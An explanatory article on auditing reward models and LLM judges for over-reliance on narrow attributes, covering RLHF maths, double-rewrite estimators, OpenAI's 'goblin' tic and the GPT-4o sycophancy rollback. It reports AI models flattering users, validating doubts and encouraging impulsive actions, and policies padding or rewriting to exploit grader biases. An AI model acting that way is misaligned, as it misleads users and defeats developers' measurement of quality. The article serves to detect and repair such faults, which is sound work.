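# Auditing automated graders for over-optimisation on a narrow attribute

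## What it means for a grader to be over-optimised on one attribute

An automated grader scores or ranks the outputs of an AI model. Developers build graders because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a chatbot requires judging far more answers than a company could pay people to read. They use some of the results to compare finished models and others to train a model, called the policy, which can learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. An attribute is any property of the policy's answers that can be described in a few words, such as length, bullet points, hedging, agreement with the user or use of a favourite word.

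Problems start when a grader gives an attribute too much weight. If it scores longer answers higher whatever they contain, a policy trained against it may learn to pad its answers. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a score after the quality it was meant to measure has stalled or begun to fall. An audit tries to find the attributes on which this could happen, preferably before anyone trains a policy.

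### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model gives each answer a single number. As Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, describe, developers usually make one by adding a small layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a score. The training data are comparisons: a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. Nobody supplies the scores themselves. Training finds scores that predict the labels, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

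P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. The chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Adding ten points to every answer's score for a given prompt changes no predictions. A score of 7 is therefore meaningless by itself, so audits use score differences between answers to the same prompt.

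Training with this formula can teach a reward model to favour a narrow attribute, because any property that helps predict the annotators' choices lowers the training error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many of the leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn to favour lists from this pattern, whether or not the annotators chose those answers for their lists.

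An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two, often using written criteria. It typically writes out some reasoning before the verdict. The weight it gives to an attribute comes from its general training and the wording of the prompt, so editing the criteria may change that weight. But because the judge needs no preference comparisons of its own, an auditor has no single dataset in which to look for the cause.

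For both kinds of grader, reliance on an attribute is how much the score changes when only that attribute changes. If a judge picks winners instead of giving scores, its reliance is how often its pick changes.

### Training against a grader

In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. This repeats with new prompts. When the grader is a reward model fitted to human choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

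Without any brake, this loop drives the policy towards whatever scores highest, including odd text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for straying. The policy is then trained to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy, meaning the policy as it stood before this training. The KL divergence takes the answers that the current policy writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy. It is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets the price of each unit of change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the usual reason for the penalty: a reward model learns from answers that the reference policy produced, so its scores are accurate only in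 that neighbourhood. Where a fixed rule does the grading, for instance by checking a final number against the known solution, they see no such worry and drop the penalty.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as the starting point for their analysis:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

This solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so their formula looks slightly different.) The KL penalty therefore gives no special protection against a faulty attribute. If the grader adds b points for bullet lists, the odds of a list against an equally good paragraph rise by a factor of e^(b/β). The penalty limits how far the policy moves in total, but the direction depends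 on the grader's scores. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a grader, without any training. It draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one the grader scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

### A fault in the grader and a fault in the policy

People often treat two faults as one. The grader may give too much weight to an attribute, and the policy may have exploited that weight. Either fault can occur without the other.

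A faulty grader does not always damage training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared a policy trained on correct scores with one trained on scores that are wrong only for answers the initial policy rarely writes. They proved that the two policies stay close for a given length of training if those answers are rare enough at the start. The threshold for "rare enough" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the result gives no guarantee for a long run. The proof also covers only a simplified case with one prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because an answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability. The researchers also argue that a wrong score usually does no harm if it is still below the policy's average score at the start, and that some errors help by marking down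 a mediocre answer on which training would otherwise get stuck.

Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. In their formula, the change in how often the policy agrees is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reference policy's rate of agreement on that prompt. If the reference policy nearly always corrects the user, p is close to zero, so there is very little agreement to amplify.

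Their experiments also show that the effect of optimisation can depend heavily on the prompt. They generated 128 answers to each question, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in half of them and correct it in the other half, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n then raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, which an average over all prompts could easily hide. The average scores within a prompt predict the direction of change under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse it.

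Conversely, a policy can acquire an attribute to which the grader gives no weight. Shapira and colleagues say that optimisation can amplify a bias in the scores but cannot create one, which is true of the exact optimisation they analyse but not of every algorithm in use. Liu and colleagues found a clear exception in GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In their experiments the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no term for length. But GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) is penalised a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and wrong answers tend to get longer. When the researchers removed this division, along with a second normalising term, incorrect answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. They also list five open-source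 implementations of PPO, another common training algorithm, and found the same division by length in all of them.

Answers still grew somewhat under the corrected algorithm while the reward was rising, so the artefact does not account for all of the lengthening. But blaming the grader on the basis of the outputs alone would have been at least partly wrong.

### When reliance is excessive

Some reliance is right. A person who asks how to bleed a radiator is probably better off with numbered steps than with a paragraph, and a grader that scored the two alike would be missing something. An audit therefore has three questions to answer:

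1. Does the grader respond to the attribute?
2. Is the response excessive?
3. Will training exploit it?

Whether a grader responds too strongly to an attribute depends on the standard it is compared with. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare graders with people. They made pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute and recorded the skew rate, the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the answer with more of that attribute. They consider a skew rate ideal when it is close to that of human raters, even if that is far from 50%. For example, the graders they tested preferred the list in 89.5% of the pairs that tested list formatting, but people tended to prefer the list too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

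Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use correctness instead. They ask only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, so that wordiness alone never makes a wrong answer beat a right one. On grade-school mathematics problems, an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones erred the other way and could rank a shorter wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data curated to remove the preference for length. A grader can evidently favour or penalise an attribute too much, and pushing it away from the attribute doesn't guarantee that the bias will be fixed.

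Human preference and correctness can give different verdicts on a grader that rewards agreement with the user. If annotators tend to favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief, a reward model that learns their preferences faithfully will match their judgments and still reward falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to this kind of preference data. Correctness seems the better standard where a question has a right answer, but for list formatting or tone, readers' preferences may be the only standard available.

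### A worked example

Suppose a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus a bonus of 0.5 points per 100 words. Huang and colleagues use the same form, quality plus a term that depends on one characteristic. The size of the bonus is not outlandish either: a common correction for length, which they test as a baseline, subtracts 0.001 points per character, or about 0.6 points per 100 English words. (Reward models differ in scale, so the comparison is rough.)

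Now take two answers to the radiator question. Answer A gives the right steps in 100 words and has a quality of 3. Answer B forgets to tell the reader to turn the heating off first, and has a quality of 2. On quality alone, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a 27% chance of winning. The bonus changes that as B gets longer, assuming the padding leaves its quality at 2:

| Length of B | Score of A | Score of B | Implied chance that B wins |
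|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 3.5 | 3.0 | 38% |
| 300 words | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 400 words | 3.5 | 4.0 | 62% |

The worse answer wins once it passes 300 words. More generally, a worse answer wins when the bonus for its extra words exceeds its deficit in quality. With this grader, 200 extra words make up for a deficit of one full point.

The grader responds to length, and by construction it responds too much, because "quality" already includes whatever the extra words are worth to the reader. A real auditor sees only the scores, 4.0 and 3.5, and cannot tell how much of each is quality. Huang and colleagues estimate the split statistically, but they have to assume that long and short answers are equally good on average. Where longer answers are better, their method would remove credit that those answers deserve.

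With the same grader, whether training will exploit the bonus depends on the penalty strength β and on how often the reference policy already writes answers that earn it. Suppose the reference policy writes one answer like the 400-word B for every 20 like A, and β is 0.5. B leads by 0.5 points, so the exact solution multiplies its odds by e^(0.5/0.5), about 2.7, and the policy ends up writing one B for about every seven As. Training on quality alone would have cut B to about one for every 150 As. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, about 148, and the policy writes about seven Bs for each A. But if the reference policy had written only one B for every million As, the same factor would raise that to only about 148 per million.

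This is a reason to distrust any single accuracy figure for a grader. Shang and colleagues devised measures that weight each wrong ranking by how much it is likely to harm a particular policy in training. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the problem:

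- Ordinary outputs and training logs can reveal that an attribute is on the rise, as with the word "goblin" in OpenAI's models, and suggest where to look for the cause.
- Paired rewrites change one attribute of an answer and measure what happens to the score, which is the most direct test of reliance.
- Human judgements and known right answers, applied to the same pairs, help to separate excessive reliance from the legitimate kind.
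- Automated searches can turn up attributes that nobody thought to test.
- Synthetic preference data, meaning comparisons in which a model wrote the answers or chose the better one, let researchers plant a suspected fault in a grader or try to train it out.
- Checks on model-written examples establish how far such tests can be trusted, since a model asked to change one attribute may change others too.
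- Tests under optimisation run best-of-n or actual training against the grader and trace its score against true quality, to find out whether a policy exploits the fault.

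## Evidence from ordinary outputs and training logs

The easiest way to audit a grader is to look at answers the policy has already written. The auditor marks which answers have the attribute and compares their scores with those of the other answers. Developers already have the scores, since training against a grader produces one for every answer. However, answers with the attribute usually differ from the others in further ways, and those differences may explain any gap in scores.

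### The simple estimator

The simplest comparison is a difference between two averages:

mean score of answers with the attribute − mean score of answers without it

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the naive estimator and use film reviews to explain what can go wrong. Suppose that the attribute is positive sentiment, and that the negative reviews in a dataset happen to contain more typos. Suppose also that the grader ignores sentiment altogether, giving 2 points to a clean review and 0 to one with typos. With some invented counts:

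| Reviews | Clean (2 points each) | With typos (0 points each) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positive | 90 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 negative | 60 | 40 | 1.2 |

The estimator attributes 0.6 points to positive sentiment, although sentiment has no effect on the grader's score. Typos are a confounder, meaning something that affects the score and is correlated with the attribute. The error equals the typo penalty (2 points) times the gap in typo rates (30 percentage points). Neither factor shrinks as the dataset grows, so more data gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong value. A confounder can also hide real reliance on an attribute. If the grader took 0.6 points off every positive review, the two averages in this dataset would be equal.

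Reber and colleagues built a real version of this example in which they could be fairly sure of the right answer. They took IMDB film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and scored them all with a public reward model. A review's first letter should make almost no difference to its score, but the simple estimator showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, and the penalty grew as they added more typos. One review scored −7.6 with typos and −5.6 after a language model corrected them. Their own method, which compares a rewritten text with a second rewrite that restores the attribute, gave estimates near zero throughout.

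In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a review is, and whose scores should not depend on length. They kept the number of reviews at 9,374 but changed the mix so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple estimate of the effect of length changed with the mix, even though the classifier stayed the same. Two auditors with different datasets could therefore reach different conclusions about the same grader.

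Reber and colleagues also compared the two methods on several leading reward models. The simple estimator gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers even with correctness held fixed. But the simple estimator can make a repair look more effective than it is. One of the models tested was a revision of another, meant to reduce its length bias among other faults, and the improvement looked smaller under double rewriting.

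### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A better method compares only answers to the same prompt. For each prompt that has answers both with and without the attribute, the auditor subtracts the mean score of the answers without it from the mean score of those with it, then averages these differences over the prompts.

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of everything they share, such as the topic, the difficulty and the user. It also cancels any arbitrary constant that the reward model may add to the score of every answer to that prompt. If prompts that are often answered with lists have a high constant, lists will seem to raise the score in a comparison across prompts.

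Matched answers still differ in ways other than format. For example, a policy may write a list when it has more steps to give. Suppose a grader awards one point for a complete answer and nothing for using a list, and that three quarters of the lists and a quarter of the paragraphs are complete. Lists will then score half a point higher on average in the matched comparison. An auditor who suspects this can compare complete lists with complete paragraphs. The same method works for any other confounder the auditor has thought of and can measure, but each extra condition leaves fewer answers to compare.

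Comparisons can also be confounded when the answers come from different models, as they do in many public datasets, because a model that writes better answers may also use more lists. Sampling all the answers from one policy at one stage of training avoids this problem. The result then applies only to prompts on which that policy sometimes uses the attribute and sometimes doesn't, since a prompt it always answers with a list provides no answer without one for comparison.

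### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used a same-prompt comparison to investigate why its models had begun to put goblins and other creatures into their metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It has not published the starting rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether "goblin" was still rare after the increase or had become common enough to be a nuisance.

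The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of it in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt (standing instructions to the model) asked for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

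OpenAI points out that this concentration made a general drift in internet language an unlikely cause. But it did not yet show that a grader was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playfulness may produce some mentions of goblins even if training did not encourage them, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs its models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those from the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, showing what OpenAI calls "positive uplift" in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

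The published figure of 76.2% is the share of datasets in which outputs with creature words scored higher. The Deep Feed (2026) misreported it as the size of the effect, saying that the reward model scored these outputs "76.2% more favorably". A dataset in which they gained a hundredth of a point counts as much as one in which they gained a whole point. The figure also doesn't give the share of individual comparisons in which the output with a creature word scored higher.

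OpenAI did not publish the size of the uplift, any confidence intervals or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the words had no effect on the signal and each dataset had an even chance of coming up positive, 16 or more out of 21 would do so about 1.3% of the time. With several hundred datasets, chance could not plausibly explain the result. OpenAI also picked this signal out from others, and examining more signals makes it more likely that one will look suspicious by chance. Still, the finding is probably real, because the breakdown by personality had already pointed to Nerdy using different data.

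It is less clear what the signal was rewarding. Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the topic as an explanation, but outputs with goblins were presumably more playful in other ways, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. It may have rewarded the word itself, creature metaphors, or only the tone that came with them. A policy would learn to write "goblin" in any of these cases. The distinction matters for the repair, because a signal that rewards the tone may go on to encourage some other tic. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer noun and scoring the output again would help show which feature the signal rewarded.

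#### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in outputs written without that prompt. OpenAI tracked the rate of goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from outputs with the prompt to those without it.

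One way this can happen is through reuse of the model's outputs. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain goblins, so the model starts to mention goblins more often. Developers then use some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is shown, and these examples need not include the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were relevant.

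Transfer fits these logs well. However, the two curves could also have risen together because of a common cause, such as another reward signal that favoured mentions of creatures in every setting. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward and counting mentions of goblins would test this directly, but OpenAI does not report having done so.

#### The repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often once the personality was retired. This drop is weak evidence about the grader, because we would expect mentions to fall when OpenAI stopped sending the Nerdy prompt.

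GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. By then the habit no longer depended on the prompt. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

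### The GPT-4o rollback

The word "goblin" is easy to count, but no word count would have revealed a more serious fault that OpenAI had missed a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

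OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

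A fault can arise like this without any change to the existing signals. Suppose the primary signal scores a sycophantic answer one point below an honest one, and user ratings score it two points above. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and ratings have 10%, the sycophantic answer trails by 0.7 points. At 60% and 40% it leads by 0.2, and training will now push the policy towards flattery. An audit of the primary signal alone would find nothing wrong. (The numbers are made up, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

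Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy. In small-scale A/B tests, which give some users the new model and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the model.

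The A/B tests were not an independent check on the grader, and adding more users would not have fixed this. OpenAI says that such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The new reward signal was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, both these ratings and the side-by-side preferences will favour a sycophantic model. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and will block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

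There is less evidence about the cause than in the goblin case. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison of scores for agreeable and honest answers, and no results from leaving out one change at a time. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What reward models pick up from human comparisons

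In both cases OpenAI was looking for the source of a habit it had already noticed in a policy. Researchers who can train reward models themselves can look at an earlier stage, when the models learn from ordinary human comparisons. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) does this by separating what a reward model has memorised about particular comparisons from the general rules it applies to new ones.

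They used two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs of answers from 21 different language models. The English part of Community Alignment that they used has about 137,000 pairs, all written by one model. For each dataset they trained the same small reward model, with 1 billion parameters, on 25 different subsets. Each user's comparisons appeared in 20 of the subsets and were missing from the other five. For every pair they could then calculate:

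memorisation = average P(human's choice) when the pair was in training − average P(human's choice) when it was not

If a reward model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair and 0.30 when trained without it, the difference is 0.65, and the model gets the pair right only because it has seen the pair. If the probability is 0.95 in both cases, the model doesn't need to memorise the pair, because the rules it learned from other pairs are enough.

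The researchers then had language models label each answer for 84 attributes and checked which attributes predicted the results. When people had chosen the longer or more complex answer, the reward models usually predicted this without having seen the pair, but they had to memorise the pairs in which people had chosen the simpler one. In PRISM, the pairs that depended most on memorisation had very short preferred answers, sometimes a single word. The models also readily generalised to favouring answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

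Auditing a reward model on its own training data makes it look less biased towards long answers than it is, because it has learned many of that data's exceptions to the rule that longer is better. On new answers, which are all it will score while a policy is being trained, it reverts to that rule.

The sycophancy results were less expected. The labels did little to predict performance overall, but the reward models tended to predict worse on unseen pairs when only the preferred answer was labelled as accepting the user's framing without question. So, if anything, these models underestimated how much people liked having their framing accepted.

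PRISM also shows that matching on the prompt can leave large confounds. Its first-turn comparisons pair answers from different models to the same prompt, and one of the strongest predictors of memorisation was which models had written them. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of generally preferred models, and did badly on unseen pairs in which such a model lost. An attribute could therefore look valuable in this data only because it was typical of a popular model.

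Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations. They did not edit any answers to see whether length changed the score, and their estimates are noisy because each pair was absent from only five training runs. They also trained for three passes over the data although validation results were best after one, so their models probably memorised more than carefully trained ones would. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but much larger reward models may behave differently.

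### A reward model with labelled scores

Some developers have tried to design graders whose reliance on each attribute is visible. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which gives an answer 19 separate scores with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network uses the prompt to set each score's weight in the total. In principle, an auditor can look up how much of a high total came from verbosity and how much from helpfulness.

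The designers found that most of the 19 scores were positively correlated with verbosity. They corrected this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on the UltraFeedback dataset. But the correlation depends on the dataset as well as the grader, as in the experiments with film reviews, so it may well reappear on other answers. The correction also penalises longer answers that are better, as does the length correction of Huang and colleagues.

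An informal 2026 audit tested each of the 19 scores on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons, by counting how often the score was higher for the answer people had chosen. Only one score reached the audit's 65% threshold, compared with 17 on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs contrast more sharply. The verbosity score was higher for the chosen answer in 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs. However, this score is meant to measure verbosity, not to predict people's choices, and it may have measured verbosity well on a dataset whose annotators often chose the less wordy answer.

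To test this, the audit used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including verbosity. It selected pairs of answers that differed by at least two points on one attribute and by no more than one point on each of the others. On 200 pairs selected for verbosity, the verbosity score picked the wordier answer 95% of the time. On the pairs selected for helpfulness, the helpfulness score picked the more helpful answer 67% of the time, and four scores with other names did slightly better, at 71–72%. A score's name evidently doesn't guarantee that it measures the named attribute and nothing else.

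There are two reasons to treat these results with some care. ArmoRM had trained on the original HelpSteer dataset, which uses the same five ratings as HelpSteer2, so HelpSteer2 resembled data it had already seen. The audit also reports scores for "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", which are not among the 19 names on the model's Hugging Face page. The five HelpSteer names are on that page, and the results for those are the safest to use.

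Selecting pairs this strictly isolates an attribute about as well as an auditor can without editing any answers. The paired answers can still differ in ways that nobody rated, and few pairs qualify. The audit found only 35 for complexity.

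## Rewriting one attribute and comparing the scores

Few existing answers form pairs that differ in only one attribute. An auditor can make such pairs by asking a language model, called the rewriter, to add the attribute to an answer or remove it, and can then score both versions. This works for almost any answer, and the two versions share a prompt and most of their content. The main difficulty is that the rewriter usually changes other things too.

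### Reliance as a treatment effect

The effect of a drug on a patient is the difference between how the patient would fare with it and without it. Reber and colleagues define a grader's reliance on an attribute in the same way. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be an answer with the attribute and Y(0) the same answer without it, identical in every other respect. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

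where R is the grader's score and E means the average over the prompts and answers in the dataset. In medicine, nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment. But a grader can score any text, so the auditor lacks only the other version of the answer, which a rewriter can try to supply.

The ATE combines the effect of removing the attribute from answers that have it with the effect of adding it to answers that lack it. Statisticians call these the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU):

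ATT = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1 ]

ATU = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0 ]

W is 1 if the original answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The ATT is how many points answers with the attribute would lose on average without it, and the ATU is how many points the other answers would gain on average with it. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the share of answers in each group.

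The two effects differ if the attribute is worth more in some answers than in others and the policy already tends to use it where it is worth more. Suppose a grader adds 1 point for a list when the prompt is a how-to question and subtracts 0.2 points for a list otherwise. The policy writes lists for 80 of 100 how-to questions and for 10 of 100 others:

| Answers | How-to questions | Other questions | Average effect of a list |
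|---|---|---|---|
| With a list | 80 | 10 | 0.87 (ATT) |
| Without a list | 20 | 90 | 0.02 (ATU) |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0.40 (ATE) |

An auditor who wants to know whether training will produce more lists should look mainly at the answers that lack them. The ATU of 0.02 suggests little pressure to add lists on average, although 20 of those answers would gain a full point from one. The ATT of 0.87 is more useful for predicting how far scores would fall if the policy stopped writing lists.

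*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the isolated effect of an attribute from its natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. For example, humorous film scripts also tend to be more optimistic, so the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of optimism. An audit of whether a grader relies on an attribute needs to measure the isolated effect. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without goblins came closer to measuring a natural effect, because it did not separate the word from the playful tone around it.

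Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect without rewriting anything. They represent the rest of each text as a set of numbers, then compare texts with similar numbers by combining reweighting with a model that predicts the outcome. This avoids the rewriter's mistakes, but anything the numbers leave out can bias the estimate. A more detailed representation leaves out less, but it may predict the attribute so well that hardly any texts with the attribute have comparable texts without it. Rewriting avoids this problem because it creates the comparable text.

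### The bias in a single rewrite

In the simplest version of the test, the rewriter reverses the attribute in each answer and the auditor compares the result with the original. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter. For length, they told it to make each answer longer or shorter and to change nothing else. The estimate for each answer is

- R(original) − R(rewrite), if the original has the attribute;
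- R(rewrite) − R(original), if it doesn't.

However, GPT-4o also corrected typos, removed stray HTML tags, tidied the formatting and made the tone slightly more formal. A grader may reward these off-target changes. For example, one answer about computer storage began "Pros for ssd's", followed by a run of points separated by dashes. When asked to lengthen it, GPT-4o also corrected "ssd's" to "SSDs" and tidied the list. ArmoRM's score for the answer rose from 0.134 to 0.174, and an auditor using a single rewrite would attribute the whole increase to length.

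Clean-up biases the estimate upwards for answers that lack the attribute, because the cleaner version is the one that has it. For answers that start with the attribute, the cleaner version is the one without it, so the bias is downwards. If a share p of the answers have the attribute, the bias in the ATE is

bias = (1 − p) · c₀ − p · c₁

where c₀ is the average number of points that clean-up adds to answers lacking the attribute, and c₁ is the same for answers that have it. If the groups are equally large and equally untidy, the errors cancel in the ATE, though the ATT will still be too low and the ATU too high. If one group is untidier, the ATE will be wrong as well.

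A language model's rewrite can raise a paper's score whichever way it changes the attribute being tested. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two language models rewrote each of 120 machine-learning conference submissions in more technical language and, separately, in plainer language. Five LLM judges then reviewed all the versions. On average, the technical versions scored 0.142 points higher than the originals, and the plainer versions scored 0.034 points higher. Because language models wrote both versions, it is better to compare them with each other than with the originals. The technical versions scored 0.108 points higher than the plainer ones, which suggests that the judges modestly preferred technical language. An auditor who compared only the plainer versions with the originals would conclude that the judges preferred plain language.

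*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) also tested both directions, but on different answers. A language model proposed behaviours that might explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. A rewriter then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. With GPT-4o proposing the behaviours and the public reward model FsfairX as the grader, adding the behaviour had the expected effect in 46% of cases and removing it in 44%. Both had the expected effect in 36%, so about 18% of the behaviours had it in only one direction.

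Some of these may be real differences between the effects of adding and removing a behaviour. But clean-up would make additions look more successful than removals, and He and colleagues report a higher success rate for additions in 21 of the 24 combinations of reward model and explanation method, usually by a few points. They also found that removals were lower-quality rewrites, which could produce the same gap.

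### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, corrects for clean-up by rewriting each answer twice. The second rewrite restores the attribute to its original state, and the auditor compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both should then contain the same kinds of off-target change. The steps are:

1. Label each answer according to whether it has the attribute.
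2. Ask the rewriter to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Give the rewriter its own output and ask it to reverse the attribute again.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over the answers that originally had the attribute to get the ATT, over those that lacked it to get the ATU, and over all answers to get the ATE.

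If Re(y, 1) means rewriting answer y to have the attribute and Re(y, 0) means rewriting it to lack the attribute, the difference in step 4 is

- R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)), if y has the attribute;
- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)), if it doesn't.

The film reviews with typos planted only in those that start with a vowel show the difference between the two methods. FsfairX gave these scores to the review quoted in the paper:

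| Version | Starts with | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It" | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great" | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It" | None | −5.6 |

A single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as though starting with a vowel had lowered the review's score by two points. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

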